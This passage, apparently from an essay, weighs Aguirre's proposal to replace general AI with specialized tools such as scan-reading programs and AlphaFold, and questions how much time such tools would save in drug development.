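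Instead of general AI, Aguirre proposes leaving open-ended judgement to people and giving them specialized tools for the bounded parts of their work. Doctors already use programs that read scans, and biologists use AlphaFold. Whether this would capture most of the benefit of general AI depends on how much of a job's value lies in the bounded parts. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients mainly because of slow trials and difficult decisions, predicting protein shapes faster will shorten that time only slightly. A general system might not shorten it much either, because patients' bodies would still take as long to respond.
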